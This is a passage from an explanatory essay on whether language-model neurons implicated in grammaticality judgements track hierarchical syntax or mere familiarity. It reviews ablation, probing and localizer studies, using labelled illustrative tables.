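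Removing the English L neurons also did more harm on hierarchical Jabberwocky than removing random neurons (p = 0.003). This effect could come from L neurons that handle unfamiliar words, as the familiarity hypothesis supposes, or from the general-purpose neurons that L probably contains in any case. The prediction that L would matter *more* than H failed, but the experiment does not rule out a smaller contribution from neurons that respond to unfamiliar input.

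Averaging by token position is also a little harder to trust with nonce words, because they split into varying numbers of tokens. After ten worked examples full of them, the same position may hold an article in one prompt and the middle of a nonce noun in another, so an average over prompts may not suit either. The random set partly controls for this because it has the same problem.

### What the researchers concluded

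Sankaranarayanan and colleagues conclude that both sets of neurons respond primarily to the structure of the grammar and depend only "to a minor extent" on meaning or on familiar language. In their view, the models contain mechanisms for judging grammaticality that are selective for hierarchical structure "in a highly abstract manner". In the abstract, they state without qualification that sensitivity to hierarchy is not tied to meaning or to in-distribution inputs. In the appendix, they more cautiously describe the neurons as at least partially sensitive to structure.

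They accept that some neurons respond both to hierarchy and to familiar language, but say that these are not the majority. They give no count. Ablating a whole set of neurons couldn't provide a count, because losing a minority of them might cause all of the damage.

Their stated limitations are more substantial. A single neuron may respond to many features at once, so its activity is often hard to interpret. H and L are unordered collections, and the researchers don't know how many separate mechanisms either one contains or what those mechanisms do. They tested only grammaticality judgements, so they can't say how the neurons affect other tasks. A prompt that asks about grammar may also prime a model to attend to valid linguistic structure in general. They say this about the accuracy differences, but it applies equally to the neurons, which they found with the same type of prompt.

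The phrase "to a minor extent" is hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures, because the models lost more than half of their above-chance performance when the content words were replaced. The H neurons may still function the same way with both vocabularies, with the loss coming from elsewhere in the network, but that is a narrower claim than the one in the abstract.

### The article at the end

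The neurons that carried over may respond to something much simpler than hierarchy, such as an article at the end of a sentence. The unacceptable hierarchical sentences that Sankaranarayanan and colleagues print end in an article in Jabberwocky ("a wug ungos snorfle the", "the gunzle is snugoed by wugen the"), just as they do in English. This is an observation about the printed sentences, not a result the researchers report.

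The cue is easy to learn from the prompt. In the English prompt they print, all five examples labelled "No" end in "a" or "the", and all five labelled "Yes" end in a noun.

Suppose a neuron F has the value 1 after a sentence that ends in an article and 0 after any other sentence. Its value depends only on the last word, not on any phrase in the sentence.

| Grammar | Acceptable sentence | F | Unacceptable sentence | F |
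| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English declarative | a woman reads a chapter | 0 | a woman reads chapter a | 1 |
| Jabberwocky declarative | a wug ungos the snorfle | 0 | a wug ungos snorfle the | 1 |
| Jabberwocky passive | the gunzle is snugoed by the wugen | 0 | the gunzle is snugoed by wugen the | 1 |
| Jabberwocky negation | the arcuplos ungo a doesn't blorft | 0 | the arcuplos ungo a blorft doesn't | 0 |
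| Jabberwocky inversion | snorfle the ungos wug a | 1 | snorfle the ungos a wug | 0 |

F separates the good sentences from the bad ones in every hierarchical grammar, in both vocabularies. If the model uses F to answer, F will have a large estimated effect in all of these grammars and so contribute to the high overlap between hierarchical English and hierarchical Jabberwocky. Removing F will then harm hierarchical judgements in both vocabularies but will not affect negation, where F is 0 for both the good and the bad sentence. Neurons like F would therefore reproduce the experiment's main findings without any sensitivity to hierarchy. By the paper's own definition, "the last word must not be an article" is a linear rule, because it refers to a position in the sentence.

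Inversion would reveal F, because it reverses the cue. If the model has learned the reversed cue from the examples, removing F might lower accuracy on inversion. If the model is biased against final articles regardless of the examples, removing F might raise accuracy. Either way, the effect should differ from the effect on negation. The published significance tests pool the three linear grammars, so they cannot show this difference.

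There are two good objections to this account. First, a model that relied on the last word alone should have done about as well on Jabberwocky as on English, since the articles are the same in both, but average accuracy fell by 18 points. So a final-article cue can't be all that the models use, although its effect may be weaker when the rest of the sentence is strange. Second, English articles need a noun after them, so a neuron that responds to a stranded article has picked up a piece of English grammar. But that piece of grammar only concerns which words can come last, and it requires no knowledge of how phrases fit inside one another. When all the bad sentences go wrong in the same place, both types of knowledge lead to the same answers.

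The experiment therefore weakens the explanation based on word-level familiarity. The H neurons stayed important when almost every noun and verb was invented, which is hard to explain if they respond only to common content words. The experiment doesn't rule this explanation out, because articles and other grammatical words are also very common and were still present. It doesn't weaken the explanation based on sequence-level familiarity, because sentences ending in "the" are rare in training text whether the word before it is "chapter" or "snorfle". Separating this kind of familiarity from structure would take different control sentences, in which bad grammar and rare word order don't coincide.

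### Harder because it is rarer

As Sankaranarayanan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, rarity alone could make position rules harder, even for a model with one shared mechanism.

The idea comes from *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), which argues that training a model to predict internet text makes it better at tasks that are common in that text than at rarer ones, even when the rarer ones are no more complex. The paper defines a task's probability as the chance that a random sample of text illustrates it. Its clearest example is a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. OpenAI's GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two. A shift of two is no harder to decode than a shift of three, but people seldom write about shifts of two.

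A sorting experiment makes a good control. GPT-4 put words into alphabetical order 80% of the time and into reverse alphabetical order 32% of the time, and McCoy and colleagues estimate that alphabetical order comes up about 150 times as often in text. Reversal alone doesn't explain the gap, because GPT-4 scored 82% for ascending order and 80% for descending order when sorting numbers, where both directions come up about equally often.

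Unfamiliar inputs can also lower accuracy when the task stays the same. Using a common cipher, GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of probable sentences and 11% of improbable ones. McCoy and colleagues found that the probability of the input affected accuracy less than the probability of the correct answer did, and GPT-3.5 showed no significant input effect on this cipher.

Nonsense words make the inputs less probable for both kinds of grammar, which fits the general fall in accuracy, but they don't make the position-rule task more common. People write grammar exercises about whether ordinary sentences are well formed, but hardly anyone writes exercises about inserting "doesn't" at position 5. A single shared mechanism would therefore also be expected to produce a gap between hierarchical and linear Jabberwocky, so the gap that remained after the vocabulary changed is not good evidence for separate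 mechanisms.

The footnote applies this explanation only to accuracy, and the neuron results are harder to reconcile with it. If one mechanism handled every grammar, hierarchical and linear grammars should share many of their most important neurons, but they shared few. Removing H should also have harmed both kinds of judgement. However, both arguments hold only if the models are reasonably good at the linear task, and in Jabberwocky they were close to guessing. At that level, the neuron rankings would be unreliable and an ablation could lower accuracy very little, whether the models used one mechanism or two. A nonsense version of the Japanese grammars might have been more informative, because Llama 3.1 70B had mastered two of the Japanese position rules, so its accuracy had room to fall.

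## Which control sentences separate familiarity from structure?

Jabberwocky sentences change the vocabulary of English but keep its usual word order, so they can provide evidence only against explanations based on word-level familiarity. Other control sentences keep the vocabulary and change the order, or change both. What a result means depends on which two kinds of sentence the researcher compares.

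### What a nonce word changes

How familiar the pieces of a nonce word are depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) lists how the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, splits several odd strings. "Thinging" becomes three tokens:

| Token | T | hing | ing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number in the vocabulary | 51 | 722 | 278 |

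The vocabulary has about 50,000 entries, and the lowest-numbered are single characters and very common letter combinations, so all three pieces are frequent in text. "T" followed by "hing" is also ordinary, because the tokenizer splits "Thing" the same way, but "ing" rarely follows them. The whole word has a new spelling, almost never occurs and has no stored meaning, though its ending still suggests a verb form, as the "-s" in "ungos" does.

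Known and invented words also produce different activations inside the network. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took 10,000 real words that the Llama 2 tokenizer splits, such as "direct" plus "ing", and made non-words by shuffling the pieces, keeping beginnings at the beginning and endings at the end. They then trained a simple classifier to distinguish words from non-words using Llama 2 7B's activations at the last piece. Its accuracy was near chance in the first layers and peaked at 89% in layer 13. At the second-to-last piece of longer words it reached only 61%, so the model seems to detect complete words and not just common runs of pieces. Llama 2 7B is one of the six models in the grammar study, and some neurons in its middle layers probably respond to whether a word is known.

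A nonce word that closely resembles a real one may not work as a nonce word. When Kaplan and colleagues added typos to familiar words, Llama 2 still matched about 40% of the misspelled words to the originals. A model might therefore give "chabter" the meaning of "chapter".

*Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that splitting ordinary words into unusual pieces can lower a model's accuracy, even though the letters and meaning stay the same. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, random splits lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points for Qwen 2.5 7B, about 13 for Llama 3.1 8B and 37 for OLMo 2 7B. Some of the loss on Jabberwocky may therefore come from the splitting alone, and how much probably depends on the model. A grammar test on real English words split into unusual pieces would measure this effect.

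### What each control keeps and changes

The table compares the main kinds of control sentence with an ordinary one. "Common order" means the order of word types, such as article, noun, verb.

| Kind of sentence | Example | Common words | Common order | Grammatical | Sensible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | a woman reads a chapter | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Jabberwocky | a wug ungos the snorfle | few | yes | yes | partly |
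| Grammatical nonsense | colorless green ideas sleep furiously | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Scrambled | reads a a chapter woman | yes | no | no | no |
| Non-word list | boker desh he the driles | few | no | no | no |
| Matched word swap | a child opens a package | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Rare but grammatical | seldom does a woman read a chapter | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Common error | the key to the cabinets are on the table | yes | yes | no | yes |

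"Common order" and "grammatical" have the same answer in each of the first six rows and differ only in the last two. Comparing sentences from the first six rows with one another therefore cannot separate sequence-level familiarity from structure.

Grammatical nonsense improves on Jabberwocky in one way, because its words are real and the model receives them as their usual tokens. If a neuron matters for judging nonsense made of real words but not for judging Jabberwocky, unfamiliar words are the likely reason, because both kinds of sentence are grammatical and follow a common word order. The nonsense sentences have to be new, though, because a model has probably seen famous ones many times, such as "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which linguists have quoted since 1957.

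Scrambling a sentence keeps its words and removes its structure, but it also makes the word order rare. Milder scrambling does not help much. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) shuffled only five neighbouring tokens, or inserted or deleted one to five, and most of the resulting sentences were still both ungrammatical and improbable.

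Non-word lists are the least informative control to compare with ordinary sentences, because vocabulary, order, grammar and meaning all change at once. It is more useful to compare them with Jabberwocky sentences, which also contain mostly invented words. Word-level familiarity cannot explain a difference between the two, although order still can.

A matched word swap replaces each content word with another of similar frequency and length while keeping the grammar the same. It shows how much a neuron's value changes when only the words differ. Suppose the value changes by 0.4 when a sentence becomes ungrammatical and by 0.3 when "child" replaces "woman". The grammatical error then changes the value by only 0.1 more than the word swap does. Swaps can still change how familiar a phrase is, since "opens a package" may be more common than "reads a chapter". The next section discusses BLiMP-Lex,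 a control of this kind.

The two remaining explanations predict opposite responses to rare constructions and common errors. A neuron that tracks sequence-level familiarity should respond weakly to "seldom does a woman read a chapter" and strongly to the sentence about the key, which Wang and colleagues use as an example. A structural neuron should do the reverse. People often make the error in the key sentence because the plural "cabinets" comes right before the verb, although the subject, "key", is singular.

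Rare constructions tend to be more complicated than common ones. "Seldom does a woman read a chapter" has an extra verb, "does", before the subject. A model could fail on such sentences because their structure is harder, even if it uses the same mechanism for them as for easy ones. Researchers therefore need either several rare constructions that differ in complexity or common constructions that are as complex as the rare ones.

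### Jabberwocky probing

Researchers used nonsense sentences to question claims about syntax in language models several years before the ablation study. They relied on probes, small classifiers trained to read some property of a sentence from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, though the model may not use it.

In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) argued that probes for sentence structure might depend on meaning instead. In "the dog chased the ball", "dog" and "chased" often occur together in text, so a probe could link them without using any grammar. Maudslay and Cotterell trained two probes on ordinary English, using activations from BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Each probe had to recover the parse tree, a diagram that links each word to the word it depends on. They then tested the probes on sentences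 in which invented words of the same grammatical form replaced the content words. For example, "dogs" would become an invented plural noun, and the correct tree would stay the same.

Averaged over the three models, the share of links the first probe identified was 15.4 percentage points lower on nonsense sentences. With BERT, it still scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline that had information only about each word and its position. The second probe estimated how far apart two words are in the tree. On nonsense sentences, BERT's lead over a baseline that ignored the words shrank by 53%, and RoBERTa's by 77%. GPT-2 did slightly worse than the crudest method, which links each word to its neighbour.

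Maudslay and Cotterell attribute these drops to lost meaning cues, but unfamiliar input would explain them equally well. A model that rarely encounters such strings may represent their structure less clearly, even if it does not need meaning to find the structure of ordinary sentences. The probes could also have missed structure that was there, because they were trained on activations from ordinary words and nonce words produce different ones. Maudslay and Cotterell acknowledge this possibility and recommend training probes on Jabberwocky as well, which they could not do because they had too few invented words.

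Nobody seems to have settled the question with the same test. *Derivational Probing* (2025) and Li and Kim's *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) both list Jabberwocky sentences as a control for future research. The indirect evidence is mixed.

Li and Kim tested sentences made of real words but with implausible meanings. They averaged the activations for grammatical sentences and for ungrammatical ones, then classified new sentences by their position on the line between the two averages. When they trained this probe on plausible sentences and tested it on implausible ones, accuracy fell by only 1.06 points on average across 25 models. If meaning matters so little, much of the drop on Jabberwocky could come from unfamiliar words. However, the comparison is loose because recovering a whole parse tree may depend more on meaning than deciding whether a sentence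 is grammatical does.

*Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) removes the unfamiliarity by training one model on natural text and another on Jabberwocky text, then testing each on the kind of text it was trained on. A remaining gap in performance then points to lost meaning cues. The gap was large for models with ordinary training and smaller for models that had first trained on artificial data with explicit structure. Meaning cues therefore matter, at least for predicting text. For this design to work, the nonce words must not replace real words one for one throughout the training text. Otherwise "wug" would occur in all the contexts where "dog" used to, and the model could learn its meaning from them.

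Probing has also produced the best evidence so far against sequence-level familiarity. Li and Kim trained some of their probes on grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth and ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth. A probe that learned to recognise probable text from these examples should have done no better than chance on new sentences. But accuracy fell by at most 3.19 points in any model, and it rose in some. Successful probes averaged only about 67% on English in the five strongest models, so a three-point drop would be nearly a fifth of their lead over chance. Familiarity may therefore contribute something, but it cannot be the main signal.

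Wang and colleagues found similar results. Their probe, trained on ordinary and damaged sentences, detected errors in linguist-written grammar tests better than sentence probability did. On BLiMP, a large collection of English minimal pairs, the probe's scores correlated only weakly with sentence probability (0.23 to 0.31). But another probe could estimate sentence probability from the same kind of activations, explaining 51% to 68% of its variation at the last token. Since a model's activations contain information about both grammaticality and familiarity, an ablation could remove either or both.

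### Nonsense that still means something

*The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language* (Lupyan and Yang, 2026) shows how much meaning survives when content words are replaced with nonce words. Lupyan and Yang took 150 passages of about 557 tokens each, split equally among podcasts, screenplays and fiction. They chose nonce words with few close neighbours in English, and kept the grammatical words, endings, numerals and punctuation. Each content word received the same replacement throughout a passage. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to translate the altered passages into normal English.

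To score a translation, they converted it and the original passage into vectors that represent meaning and measured how similar the vectors were. The average similarity was 0.59, compared with 0.43 between the translations and randomly chosen passages of the same genre, so the model recovered content specific to each passage. The scale is coarse, because a translation with the right gist but the wrong details can score about the same as one with the right details but the wrong gist.

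Lupyan and Yang then damaged the passages further:

| What the model received | Average similarity to the original |
| --- | --- |
| Standard Jabberwocky | 0.589 |
| Every content word replaced with "BLANK" | 0.592 |
| Punctuation simplified | 0.560 |
| Auxiliary verbs also replaced | 0.558 |
| Auxiliary verbs and prepositions also replaced | 0.499 |
| Lower case only, numerals removed | 0.476 |

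Using "BLANK" for every replaced word also removed information about which words were repeated, but the average did not fall. The grammatical words and endings evidently carry a good deal of information about the topic.

Replacing the content words does not always make a sequence unfamiliar, because a model can apparently recognise a familiar text by its grammatical words alone. The model recovered the opening of *Great Expectations*, which it had certainly seen in training, almost perfectly, with a similarity of 0.99. Memory isn't necessary for a good translation, though, since one unpublished student essay reached 0.92. In nine matched pairs, texts from the training data averaged 0.69 and unpublished ones 0.61. The difference was not statistically reliable, but nine pairs could easily be too few to detect a real one.

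The models in the grammar study may not have understood their nonsense sentences this well. Lupyan and Yang found that only reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, succeeded at translation. None of the six models in the grammar study is a reasoning model, and a five-word sentence provides far less context than a long passage.

Still, the nonce words in the grammar study were not completely new by the time the model reached the test sentence. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used only seven verbs in their sentences. If all are equally common, there is a 1 − (6/7)¹⁰, or about 79%, chance that the test sentence's verb already appeared in the ten worked examples. The model could have learned from the prompt that "ungos" behaves like a verb. A stricter test would use different nonce words in the examples and the test sentence.

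### The same nonce word on both sides

Researchers can also use nonce words on both sides of the comparison, so that both sides are equally unfamiliar. The classic example is the wug test, which the psychologist Jean Berko devised in 1958 to test whether children know the rule for plurals or have only memorised the plurals they have heard. Hanna and colleagues adapted it for language models. One prompt reads "First, there was one trult. Now there are two", and the model should continue with "trults". The other starts with two trults and ends with one, so the answer is "trult". The researchers measure the probability of "trults" minus the probability of "trult".

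To see why this helps, suppose that a neuron's value is the sum of a structural part s and a part u that depends on how unfamiliar the words are. For the two prompts, the difference is:

(s₁ + u) − (s₂ + u) = s₁ − s₂

Unfamiliarity cancels out of the difference between a neuron's plural and singular values if it shifts both by the same amount. With real words, a neuron might have the value 5 when the answer is plural and 2 when it is singular. If nonce words lower both values by 1, they become 4 and 1, and the difference is still 3. But unfamiliarity could also weaken the neuron's response to structure. If nonce words halve both values, they become 2.5 and 1, and the difference shrinks to 1.5. A smaller difference on nonce words is therefore compatible with the neuron being structural, but a difference that disappears would be evidence against its being structural.

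The cancellation works only to the extent that the prompts match. In the version by Hanna and colleagues, one prompt contains "trult" and the other "trults", which may split into different numbers of tokens. A model could also use a shortcut, copying the invented word and adding an "s" whenever "two" appears.

Sentences with the same words can still differ in how familiar their word order is. The hierarchical pairs in the Jabberwocky experiment had the same nonce words on both sides, but only the unacceptable sentences ended in an article. A better pair would be "the wug by the daxes sleeps" and "the wug by the daxes sleep". The first is correct because the subject is "wug", but "daxes sleep" is the more natural sequence by itself, since plural nouns usually come before verbs without an "s". A preference for familiar neighbouring words would therefore favour the incorrect sentence.

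Using two nonce words also prevents a model from answering by picking the only new word. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025) includes two in every item for this reason, and swaps their roles across items so that a preference for one spelling doesn't help.

The most closely matched comparison keeps even the spelling constant. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) uses a token that never occurred in training and changes its vector along a single direction, which corresponds to a word's first sound. In a translation from Chinese, where nothing indicates which English article to use, this change shifted three models between "a" and "an". Because the token was absent from training, the models cannot have memorised its article. The method suits a rule that depends on one property of one word, but would be hard to extend to rules about phrases.

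Models sometimes follow an apparent rule with familiar words but not with nonce words. English speakers avoid "the asleep child" and say "the child who is asleep", and they extend this habit to invented adjectives that begin with "a". *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models follow the pattern for familiar adjectives but not for invented ones. The study compares two types of invented adjective, so a general effect of unfamiliar words would not explain the result. The models may have stored the pattern separately for each word, a possibility that nonce words are meant to test.

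Even when a test uses nonce words, a model can be more familiar with one language than another. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) reports a wug test in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish, in which accuracy followed the size of the language community. Its nonce words also differ from real words only in the first consonant, so a model could copy the real word's plural. Comparing the two members of a pair within one language is safer than comparing scores between languages.

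### The same meaning in two formats

A neuron that responds to the number 17 might represent a quantity, or it might only detect the token "17". Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, separated these possibilities by comparing digits with number words. They first gave 17 models the prompt "The number is n", with n written in digits from 1 to 40, and recorded neurons inside the MLPs. Some neurons had a bell-shaped tuning curve, where their value peaked at one number and fell off on either side. They then recorded these same neurons with "seventeen" in place of "17", and correlated the two curves.

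If a neuron only detects particular digit tokens, its curve should not carry over to words. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the average correlation between digit and word curves was 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons, and 73% to 83% of the bell-shaped neurons had a correlation above 0.5. The margin over random neurons was large in Phi but modest in Ministral, one of the Mistral models. In the Qwen models, the correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.64 and were mostly below 0.55, so their neurons seem to depend more on whether numbers are written as digits or words.

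A correlation has an advantage over the simple difference in the wug test because it stays the same if the second format raises every value by a fixed amount or halves them all. It reflects only the shape of the curve, so a format can be less familiar overall, and even produce weaker responses, without affecting the result.

Familiarity can still affect the results because small numbers are generally more common than large ones, whether written in digits or in words. A neuron that tracks frequency would therefore have a similar falling curve in both formats, which may partly explain why random neurons correlate at all. Frequency is a less convincing explanation for a neuron that peaks near 18, as one in Llama 3.1 8B does, because 18 is neither the most common number nor the rarest.

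For grammar, the test would need two ways of expressing the same structure that share as few surface cues as possible. Switching from English to Jabberwocky doesn't achieve this, because the final article reveals the answer in both. Plural subjects offer a cleaner contrast. The "s" marks the plural in "the keys are here", while "these" marks it in "these sheep are here", where the noun looks the same as its singular. If ablating neurons found with the first kind of sentence also harms judgements of the second, those neurons cannot depend only on an "s" at the end of the noun.

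## Does the way neurons are chosen favour one explanation?

How researchers choose which neurons to switch off can favour one explanation before the ablation starts. If they look for neurons whose values differ between familiar and unfamiliar text, they will tend to find neurons that respond to familiarity. Some studies compare ordinary sentences with lists of non-words, and others compare the two sentences of a minimal pair.

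### What each contrast cancels out

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, illustrate the non-word contrast with "the dog chased the cat all day long" and "lut ree umly lond e wam goving hom". The two strings differ in vocabulary, word order, meaning and grammar, so this contrast can pick out neurons that respond to any of these.

The minimal pair "a woman reads a chapter" and "a woman reads chapter a" has the same words in a different order. The table gives invented values for two neurons. The word neuron's value depends only on how common the current word is, while the order neuron's value depends on how common that word is after the preceding words.

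| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptable sentence | a | woman | reads | a | chapter | |
| Unacceptable sentence | a | woman | reads | chapter | a | |
| Word neuron, acceptable | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 17 |
| Word neuron, unacceptable | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 17 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Order neuron, acceptable | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 17 |
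| Order neuron, unacceptable | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The word neuron's differences at positions 4 and 5 cancel, because the swap only moves "a" and "chapter". The order neuron's differences add together, because "chapter" is unusual after "reads" and "a" is unusual after "chapter". A neuron that tracks phrase structure would also have a lower total for the unacceptable sentence, so the contrast can't distinguish the two.

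The cancellation is exact only if every position counts equally. Attribution patching, which Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used to rank neurons, multiplies the difference at each position by a gradient. If the gradients are −0.2 at position 4 and −0.1 at position 5, the word neuron's estimated effect is (−0.2 × −3) + (−0.1 × 3) = 0.3 instead of 0. The H set can therefore include some neurons that respond to word-level familiarity, though probably far fewer than a set chosen with non-word lists.

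The minimal-pair contrast can also miss neurons that are important to the model's performance. A neuron that strengthens stored knowledge whenever the words are common has the same value for both sentences, so it scores zero even though removing it would harm performance, while the non-word contrast would select it.

### Sentences against non-words

AlKhamissi and colleagues took their localizer from the brain-imaging work of Fedorenko's group. They applied it to 18 models, ten of which they used in the language experiments, ranging from GPT-2 Large to Llama 2 13B. A neuron in this study is one number in the vector that leaves a whole layer, so Llama 3.1 8B has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 of them. Each model read 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 lists of 12 non-words, and the researchers compared each neuron's values at the final token using a t-statistic:

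t = (mean for sentences − mean for non-word lists) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations within the two groups, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of strings. A neuron gets a high t if the difference between its group averages is large compared with its variation within the groups. AlKhamissi and colleagues kept the neurons with the highest positive t, between 0.125% and 1% of the total, and called them language units.

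The researchers cut each string to at most 12 tokens to make the strings similar in length. Twelve ordinary words usually take little more than 12 tokens, but 12 non-words take many more, so the cut probably removes much of each non-word list and often falls in the middle of a non-word. The final token would then usually complete a word in the sentences but not in the lists. Kaplan and colleagues found that activations in Llama 2 7B, one of the ten models, distinguish complete known words from non-words. Some of the language units may therefore respond to whether a known word has just ended.

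The researchers then removed these neurons and tested the models on SyntaxGym (30 grammar tests), BLiMP (67 sets of minimal pairs) and GLUE (eight tests of general language understanding). The table gives averages over the ten models, calculated from each model's published scores.

| Test | Intact | 0.125% removed, language units | 0.125% removed, random | 1% removed, language units | 1% removed, random |
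| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SyntaxGym | 80.8 | 62.8 | 80.4 | 34.4 | 78.0 |
| BLiMP | 82.7 | 71.7 | 82.5 | 58.7 | 80.8 |
| GLUE | 56.5 | 48.5 | 56.2 | 41.3 | 54.0 |

Removing 1% of neurons eliminated almost three-quarters of the models' above-chance accuracy on BLiMP, where guessing scores 50%. In some models, removing far fewer had a similar effect. Gemma 2B's accuracy fell from 81% to 56% when the researchers removed 46 neurons, but Llama 3.1 8B lost only about two points when they removed 163.

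The neurons clearly matter, but removing them damages more than grammar. Without the 1% of neurons chosen by the localizer, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" with a string of "fool"s, whereas with random neurons removed it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't understand its input and so fails at any task set in words. Within GLUE, performance fell far more on judging acceptability and sentiment than on two inference tasks. But every explanation of the neurons' role, including general damage, allows some tasks to be more fragile than others.

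They also recorded how the language units responded to new strings, including Jabberwocky sentences and scrambled real words. As in the brain's language regions, ordinary sentences produced the strongest response and scrambled non-words the weakest, with scrambled words and Jabberwocky in between. Random neurons had a different pattern. Sensitivity to both words and grammar would produce the language units' ordering, and AlKhamissi and colleagues describe the four conditions in those terms. Sensitivity to familiar input would produce it too, because ordinary sentences have common words in a common order, scrambled words have only the common words, Jabberwocky has only the common order, and scrambled non-words have neither.

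The units responded weakly to arithmetic and C++ code. That counts a little against the idea that they respond to familiar input in general, since several of these models probably trained on a good deal of code, but not against the idea that they respond to familiar English prose. The researchers did not test how removing the units affects judgements of Jabberwocky, so their study has no counterpart to the ablation by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues.

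### Very large neurons

Hanna and colleagues argue that the language localizer may have found something unrelated to language. In many models, a few outlier neurons have values up to 20 times as large as those of others in the same layer, and merely storing those values less precisely can ruin the model's performance. They say that methods based on activation differences tend to pick such neurons because of their size. If so, removing them would harm everything the model does, and the collapse on grammar tests would be a result of that general damage.

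The t-statistic partly answers this objection, because it doesn't depend on a neuron's scale. If every value of a neuron became 20 times as large, the difference between the means and the standard deviations would grow by the same factor, leaving t unchanged. An outlier therefore gets no advantage from its size alone. It can still be selected, though, if its value shifts slightly but reliably between the two kinds of string, as in this invented example with 240 strings of each kind:

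| | Mean, sentences | Mean, non-word lists | Standard deviation | t | Change when set to 0 on a typical sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary neuron | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.15 | 11 | 3 |
| Outlier neuron | 60 | 57 | 3 | 11 | 60 |

The localizer ranks the two neurons equally. But it selects the outlier for a shift of 3 between sentences and non-words, while the ablation removes 60, so most of what the later layers lose is unrelated to that shift.

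Random neurons are a poor control for this, because a random 1% of neurons contains only about 1% of the outliers. A better control would be random neurons with values as large as those of the language units. AlKhamissi and colleagues don't report one, so their results don't rule out the objection.

In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy language models lose when a few outlier neurons are removed. They studied the last layer of eight models and counted a neuron as an outlier if its value was among the most extreme 1% for at least half of 50,000 text fragments. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers. Setting 12 of them to zero in Llama 3 8B lowered its accuracy at predicting the next token from 49.2% to 41.8%, and setting 38 to zero in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters lowered it from 49.9%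 to 32.2%. Removing the same number of random neurons changed accuracy by no more than 0.1% in any model. However, Gemma 9B and OPT 13B lost less than half a percentage point without their outliers.

In most of the models, these outliers push the prediction towards common words. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the last layer's outliers and set everything else to zero, the models mostly predicted a few tokens such as "the", "a" and "in". An outlier neuron can therefore also be involved in familiarity, although this result concerns how common the predicted word is rather than the words in the input. It applies mainly to the last layer, because most of that layer's outliers were not outliers in earlier layers.

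### Minimal pairs for 67 kinds of grammar

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, used the same statistic with a much narrower contrast, between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from BLiMP. BLiMP has 1,000 minimal pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena in English. The sentences in a pair might differ in whether a verb agrees with its subject, or in whether a question word has moved to a permitted place. The researchers tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, again treated each layer's output values as neurons, and kept the top 1% for each phenomenon.

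BLiMP pairs often differ in the form of one word, as in "this chapter" and "these chapter", so the two sentences in a pair can differ in how familiar their words are. These differences can cancel over the whole set. If another pair contrasts "these chapters" with "this chapters", then "this" and "these" each occur once in a correct sentence and once in an incorrect one. The researchers compared values only at the last token. BLiMP sentences end in a full stop, so unless the researchers removed it, the last token is the same in both sentences, and a neuron that responds only to the current token has the same value in both.

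To check that the choice of neurons was stable, Kryvosheieva and colleagues split the 1,000 pairs for each phenomenon in half and ran the selection separately on each half. The two lists shared 63% to 95% of their neurons, compared with 1% expected by chance. In a stricter version with five groups of 200 pairs, 21% to 84% of the neurons appeared on all five lists.

They then zeroed the neurons chosen with one half and measured accuracy on the other half. The model got a pair right if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Unlike the prompts of Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, this test doesn't require the model to process a question about grammar or answer "Yes" or "No", so neurons that handle only those steps can't affect the result. Accuracy fell by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 when they zeroed random neurons.

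The models differ widely around that average. The loss was 20.91 points in Gemma 3 4B and 12.72 in Mistral 7B, but 0.76 in DeepSeek 7B, less than the average loss from random neurons. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average is 3.9. The amount removed and the replacement value also matter, as the next table shows.

| Share of neurons removed | Replacement value | Loss, chosen neurons | Loss, random neurons | Difference |
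| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | zero | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1% | zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5% | zero | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |
| 1% | average | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

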